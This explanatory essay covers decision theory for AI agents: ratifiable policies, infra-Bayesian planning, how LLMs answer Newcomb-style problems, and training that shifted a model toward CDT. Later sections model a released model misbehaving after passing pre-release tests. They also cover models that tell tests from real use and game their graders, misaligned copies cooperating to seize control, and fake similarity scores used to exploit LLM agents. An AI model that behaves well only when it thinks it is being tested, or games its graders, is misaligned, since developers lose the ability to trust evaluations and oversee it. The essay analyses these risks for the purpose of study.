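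*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners chose the act with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem and in a prisoner's dilemma. The paper attributes this to expected reward being similar to expected utility in those settings. If the prediction is drawn independently of the act, the reward for each act no longer measures the policy's value.

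### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues study environments in which rewards and events may depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving probably looks better because it prevents accidents. But if a company sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. The careful policy then leads to longer journeys and smaller safety benefits than the random trial suggested.

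They consider "value-based" learners, which estimate how much reward follows each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They call a policy ratifiable if every act it ever chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Let q_π(*a*) be the expected reward for act *a* when the environment responds to policy π. For a problem with a single situation, π is ratifiable when:

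**q_π(a) ≥ q_π(b) for every act a that π sometimes chooses and every act b**

In Newcomb's problem with an independent draw, always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because under that policy q_π is $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges and its value estimates become accurate, the final policy must be ratifiable. If another act were better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this and the learner would move away from the policy.

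The learner's estimates become accurate only if it keeps trying every act. A learner that stops experimenting early may keep taking one box forever because it never discovers the extra $1,000. It then earns about a thousand times more than a learner that explored properly, much as the slower agent in Drescher's problem did better than the one that could simulate its predictor.

A ratifiable policy may or may not be the best one available. In Death in Damascus, if Death picks a city by an independent draw from the man's own policy, going to each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. Other problems have several ratifiable policies. One example is a coordination game in which a learner plays against an opponent who draws from the same policy, and each player gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing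 B are both ratifiable, so the learner may settle on always choosing B, which earns half as much.

In another example, a learner chooses A with probability *x* and B otherwise. The reward for B is −100 × (*x* − ½)², and the reward for A is always 1 higher. The best policy is to choose A 50.5% of the time, which gives an average reward of about 0.5. But because A always gives more reward than B, a value-based learner moves towards choosing A every time, and its reward falls to −24.

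A learner may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues describe a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays each option with the same probability as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would draw every round and score 0. But if the learner mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper looks better. When the learner switches to paper, the opponent does too, and scissors looks better. In their simulations, learners kept moving through the three options in longer and longer cycles. The only ratifiable policy is to play each option a third of the time, which averages −3, the worst average any policy can get. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the learners never converge.

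They don't conclude that value-based learning is useless, since most of a self-driving car's surroundings respond only to what it does. One possible remedy they mention is to train a system to predict the reward of a whole policy instead of a single act. A learner that compared the rows of the table above this way would choose *p* = 100%. When they wrote, nobody knew how practical this was, and large systems have an enormous number of possible policies.

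### Planning for the worst case

An alternative is to build an agent whose beliefs can represent a predictor from the start. An ordinary Bayesian agent is guaranteed to perform well only if its hypotheses include the true one, or something very close to it. This condition is hard to meet for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to describe, especially if that world contains other agents at least as complicated as itself.

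Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, relaxes this requirement. The agent may hold a set of hypotheses without giving each a probability, and it judges a policy by how well it would do under the least favourable hypothesis in the set. Writing *H* for the set and E_h for an expectation under hypothesis *h*, the rule is:

**Choose the π that maximises min_{h in H} E_h(U | π)**

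A hypothesis can specify how the environment responds to each policy, so it can describe a predictor that fills the box more often for agents that one-box more often. The agent can still use ordinary probabilities wherever it has good ones.

Infra-Bayesian agents also update in an unusual way. Each hypothesis includes a probability distribution and a constant. When an observation rules out a possible course of events, the agent adds the expected value of that course to the constant instead of discarding it. This is meant to keep the agent's later choices consistent with its earlier plans. In counterfactual mugging, an updateful agent discards the value of the heads outcome when it learns that the coin landed tails. If an infra-Bayesian agent has only a single precise hypothesis, though, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

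In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, presented what they call the first working implementation, for problems with a single situation and a finite number of outcomes. Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the clear box and up to $10 in the opaque one. The agent picks a probability *p* of one-boxing from a list of candidates. A predictor of accuracy α then reads the policy, and forecasts one-boxing with probability:

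**p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)**

At α = 1, the predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, as in the independent draw. At α = 0.5, it guesses at random. The expected reward per round is $10 times the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, plus $1 times the probability that the agent takes both boxes. One-boxing is therefore the best policy when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. At α = 0.9, always one-boxing earns an average of $9 per round and always two-boxing earns $2.

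Aryal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, and the agent consistently chose the best policy, switching from two boxes to one at an accuracy of 0.55. But they had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they say it had nothing left to learn. With no uncertainty, planning for the worst case had no role either. The experiment shows that an agent takes one box if it knows how the forecast depends on its policy and compares policies, as would any updateless agent with the same information. It doesn't show that an agent could discover this dependence from experience, which the value-based learners failed to do.

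Another of their experiments shows how much caution can help or hurt an agent. The agent chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and another that does so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the better lever. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows the truth. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with correct beliefs.

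A cautious agent could do badly in a race to commit. In the division of 100, suppose one of the agent's hypotheses is that its rival will demand 70 whatever the agent does. The agent is then guaranteed 30 if it yields and nothing if it stands firm. A cautious agent therefore yields, and any rival that can predict this will demand 70.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Large language models first learn by predicting text, including many people's arguments about decision theory, and then receive further training. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test the resulting models on decision theory. According to the research institute Epoch AI, the current version, DTBench, has 407 capability questions, which have correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case. A second expert checked every answer. Random guessing scores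 40% on these questions. Another 130 questions cover attitudes, such as whether the model would recommend one-boxing.

The two kinds of question are worth separating because a model may favour a theory without understanding it, or reject one it fully understands. In the 2024 work, more capable models leaned further towards EDT. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later found the same pattern in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also combines the capability questions with two other benchmarks to measure how well models reason about questions whose answers are hard to check.

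Some of the questions behind the attitude scores make a model look less sympathetic to EDT than it is. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that their program will produce an agent inclined towards CDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily give the same answer.

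*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal check from early 2026. All seven models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, gave one-boxing as their answer to Newcomb's problem. All those that answered the smoking lesion problem gave smoking as their answer. These answers fit FDT, but also the refined versions of EDT.

The author then reduced the million to $1,001. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes, and the post suggests that the models that kept to one box were reasoning from principle. The arithmetic doesn't support this. At 99% accuracy:

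One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Two-boxing is now the better policy unless the predictor is more than about 99.95% accurate, so EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend it, as CDT does. Grok got the same two figures as DeepSeek and still chose one box. A model that does this may have learned that one-boxing is the respectable answer without learning why. However, the prompts didn't specify an accuracy, so a model that assumed a perfect predictor could correctly take one box for the extra dollar.

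### How training can change the answer

Bell and colleagues' theorem covers simple learners that start with no opinions. A post from August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tests whether similar training can change the opinions of a language model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts that describe a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the same model without using any of the usual terms. In one prompt, two stallholders at a market must each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that one gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers and graded each by its average payoff against the others. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below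 it.

Suppose that 90% of a large group cooperate. A cooperator earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, and a defector earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training therefore reinforces defection, and it does so at every level of cooperation short of zero. If the model cooperates with probability *p*, its average reward is:

**p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × (−1) + (1 − p)p × 2 = p**

Each step makes defection more common and lowers the reward, until the model always defects and earns nothing. This is again Newcomb's problem with an independent draw, since the opponent's action is drawn from the same probabilities as the model's.

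The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory. In 1,000 samples, it was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. In 20 attempts before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational; in 20 attempts afterwards, it agreed 18 times. It still answered nearly 90% of the capability questions correctly, so the shift wasn't simply due to confusion about the subject.

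The experimenters designed the environment to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think it very unlikely that a developer would train a commercial model this way. Training in which many agents work together may create weaker and noisier pressure in the same direction, but over many more examples. They don't know how large the effect would be or how easily other training would reverse it. For comparison, they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time.

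The post also explains why EDT doesn't always recommend cooperation here. The two instances run separately, so one may cooperate while the other defects. If the model knows exactly how often it cooperates, its own choice provides no evidence about its twin's, and EDT recommends defection. If it considers every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely, choosing to cooperate raises its estimate of the probability that the twin cooperates to two thirds, and choosing to defect lowers it to one third. EDT still recommends defection, because the expected reward is 2/3 for defecting and 1/3 for cooperating. An updateless agent chooses the frequency itself, and because its reward equals that frequency, it always cooperates.

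### Cooperation under similarity signals

Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and often decide alike, even though they are not copies. Kundu and colleagues examined whether telling a model how similar its opponent is makes it more cooperative. In August 2026 they reported results for nine models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B and the older GPT-4o.

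Each model played a single prisoner's dilemma after reading a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten. Kundu and colleagues took ten samples for each decision. They also tested one condition that didn't mention similarity and another that told the model a score existed but was unavailable.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected practically every time. With scores, the results were:

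| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Kimi, Gemma, Qwen | Always defect at 0%, and reach full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at a score of 80%, in 70% of samples, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both acts at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

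With only ten samples, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between GPT-5.4 mini and the six models in the first row is too large to be due to chance.

The models' written reasoning suggests that most cooperated for their own benefit. They often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. As the score rose, they argued more often that similar reasoners should choose alike. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, as a CDT agent would.

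Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model. Suppose both players currently follow the same strategy, and one considers changing. It assumes that the other will make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. The strategy is stable if no change looks profitable on that assumption. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each for cooperation and 1 each for defection, with 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. A cooperator that considers defecting expects:

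**b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b**

When *b* is above one half, this is less than 2, so cooperation is stable. At *b* = 0, players treat each other as independent, and the model gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player holds the other's strategy fixed. At *b* = 1, players treat each other as copies, and the only stable strategies are those that would be best if everyone adopted them.

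Other results suggest that the models are not very good at judging what a score is evidence of. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the prompt listed the score as unavailable. The models behaved similarly whether Kundu and colleagues calculated the score from answers to moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same measure as a difference instead of a similarity. When the models were asked to read another model's reasoning and rate the similarity themselves, they systematically gave high ratings.

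Anyone who can choose the similarity score could exploit this. For example, a program that always defects could tell Kimi or Gemma that the two players are 90% similar, then collect the lone defector's reward. An agent that chose its policy well would ask how the score was produced, because a false score doesn't make the other player's choice depend on the agent's.

### From answers to behaviour

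A model's stated decision theory appears to predict its behavior poorly. In the informal check, every model endorsed one-boxing, and recent models overwhelmingly name FDT when asked. Yet almost all the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment defect unless the prompt draws their attention to similarity, and one defects even when told that the similarity is 100%. The comparison is loose because the model versions mostly differed.

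Before the experimenters trained it, Kimi K2.6 mostly sympathised with FDT, UDT and similar theories, but how often it cooperated with its twin varied with the wording of the prompt. The experimenters had chosen their 32 prompts for this variation, and nobody could have inferred from the model's opinions alone on which of them it would cooperate. Its opinions and behaviour were still connected, because training it to defect also changed its opinions.

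In these games, a model only produces text about imaginary payoffs. It may respond differently when it is managing a budget and the other party is a real program that has read its earlier transcripts. To find out, someone has to observe the model in situations like those it will face, and that observer then becomes another predictor.

### When the developer is the predictor

Developers test models before release, often in simulated environments, and use the results to decide whether to release them. The developer is like the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, and the released model is like the hitchhiker once in town. The model may now gain by behaving differently from how the developer expected when deciding to release it.

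Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied such situations in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate another before acting. Suppose a developer gets 10 and its model gets 1 if the developer releases the model and it behaves well. If the model misbehaves after release, the developer loses 90 and the model gets 2. If the developer doesn't release it, both get 0. Without simulation, a released model would misbehave, so the developer doesn't release it and both get 0.

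Now suppose that for a cost of 0.9 the developer can run a simulation that reveals exactly what the model will do. If the developer always did this, the model would always behave, and the developer could then save money by skipping the simulation. In equilibrium the developer simulates half the time and the model misbehaves 1% of the time. The developer's two options are then equally good:

Simulate first: 0.99 × 10 − 0.9 = 9

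Release without simulating: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9

The model's expected payoff is 1 whether it behaves or not. Both sides are much better off than without simulation. Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can help both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. They also find games in which simulation introduces outcomes that are worse for both.

The calculation assumes that the simulation forecasts the model's actual act. If the model chooses at random and the test is an independent draw, a model that misbehaves 1% of the time passes a single test 99 times in 100 and may still misbehave after release. A developer that already knew this rate would learn nothing from the test. A developer that didn't know the rate could run many tests, but a model with a 1% rate would pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time. Testing in this case estimates the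 model's policy but leaves its next act uncertain.

A model that can tell tests from real use is harder to predict. Its policy has separate entries for situations that look like tests and situations that don't, and the developer sees only the first. OpenAI describes models that form beliefs about their grader and adjust their behaviour to what they think it rewards. It reports that versions of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about their graders during training. Good test results are weak evidence of how such a model would behave if it thought it wasn't being graded.

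A model that can't tell whether it is being tested or has been released has a reason to behave well even if it follows CDT, like Neal's participant who may be a simulation. Suppose it gives probability *t* to being in a test and cares about the released model's payoff. With the numbers above, behaving well raises that payoff by at least 1 if this is a test and lowers it by 1 if it isn't, so the model behaves well whenever *t* is above one half. An updateless model will behave well even when it knows it has been released, if it expects the developer to forecast its policy accurately, like the hitchhiker who pays in town.

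### What should a developer do?

Developers could let training determine a model's decision theory. This requires no theory, and the most capable models already say they favour FDT. But the results depend on details that developers may choose for other reasons, such as whether they grade a model's answers against one another or how long they let it explore. A developer could train a model towards CDT without noticing, and if the model then rewrote itself, it would correct only part of the problem.

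Some of these failures might be welcome. The Kimi post notes that following CDT would make it harder for badly misaligned models to carry out certain plans for taking control, presumably because those plans need copies to cooperate without communicating. It also warns that CDT agents working for the same company may be more likely to fight over territory. Updateless models would cooperate more readily for both good and bad purposes, so which decision theory is better depends partly on how much the developer trusts the model's goals.

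A developer could instead specify the decision theory, most simply by having people decide what the model should do in a range of cases and reward it for doing that. Oesterheld (2019) points out that there are then two decision theories, the one the agent uses to get a high score and the one its overseer uses to calculate the score. The situation determines which of them describes the agent's behaviour. For example, if the overseer can't see into the boxes and scores acts as EDT does, one-boxing gets the higher score, so even an agent that thinks only about causes will take one box. If the overseer waits to see the money and scores the agent by what it receives, the agent can again drift towards taking two boxes.

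FDT and UDT have no complete definitions, and someone must choose an updateless agent's prior and the date from which it judges its choices. An agent that rigidly followed a poor prior could refuse to yield to a rival that would never yield either, or take the box with the bomb because its designer had underestimated how often notes are wrong. Aryal and colleagues' agent avoids some of this by planning for the worst case, but its designers had to tell it how the predictor worked, and so far it handles only very small problems.

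The developer could also give the model a few limited commitments and keep the power to revise them. The model might cooperate with verified copies of itself on permitted tasks, keep an agreement after the other party has done its part, and refuse demands from people who obtained its code to threaten it. Otherwise it would update in the ordinary way. This approach doesn't need a general account of what depends on a policy, because people can work that out for each case beforehand. But the argument for it comes from the thought experiments rather than from trained systems.

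Commitments that people can revise are less credible, as with open-minded Alice in the game of Chicken, but some can still deter threats even if people often overrule them. In counterfactual blackmail, even a risk-neutral researcher releases the virus only if he thinks the AI is more than 60% likely to pay. The developer of an AI that always refuses could therefore overrule it and pay in fewer than 60% of cases without making the threat worthwhile. If the developer overruled half of all refusals, the researcher would still lose $25 million on average by releasing the virus. If a virus got out anyway, overruling the AI half the time would reduce the average loss from $150 million to $125 million.

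Limits on scope are easier to exploit. If the commitment covered only threats of up to $200 million, a researcher who knew this would write a more destructive virus. The 60% figure also assumes that the researcher can't predict which refusals the developer will overrule. If he can predict that too, he will release the virus only in those cases, where the AI's commitment to refuse will not protect it.
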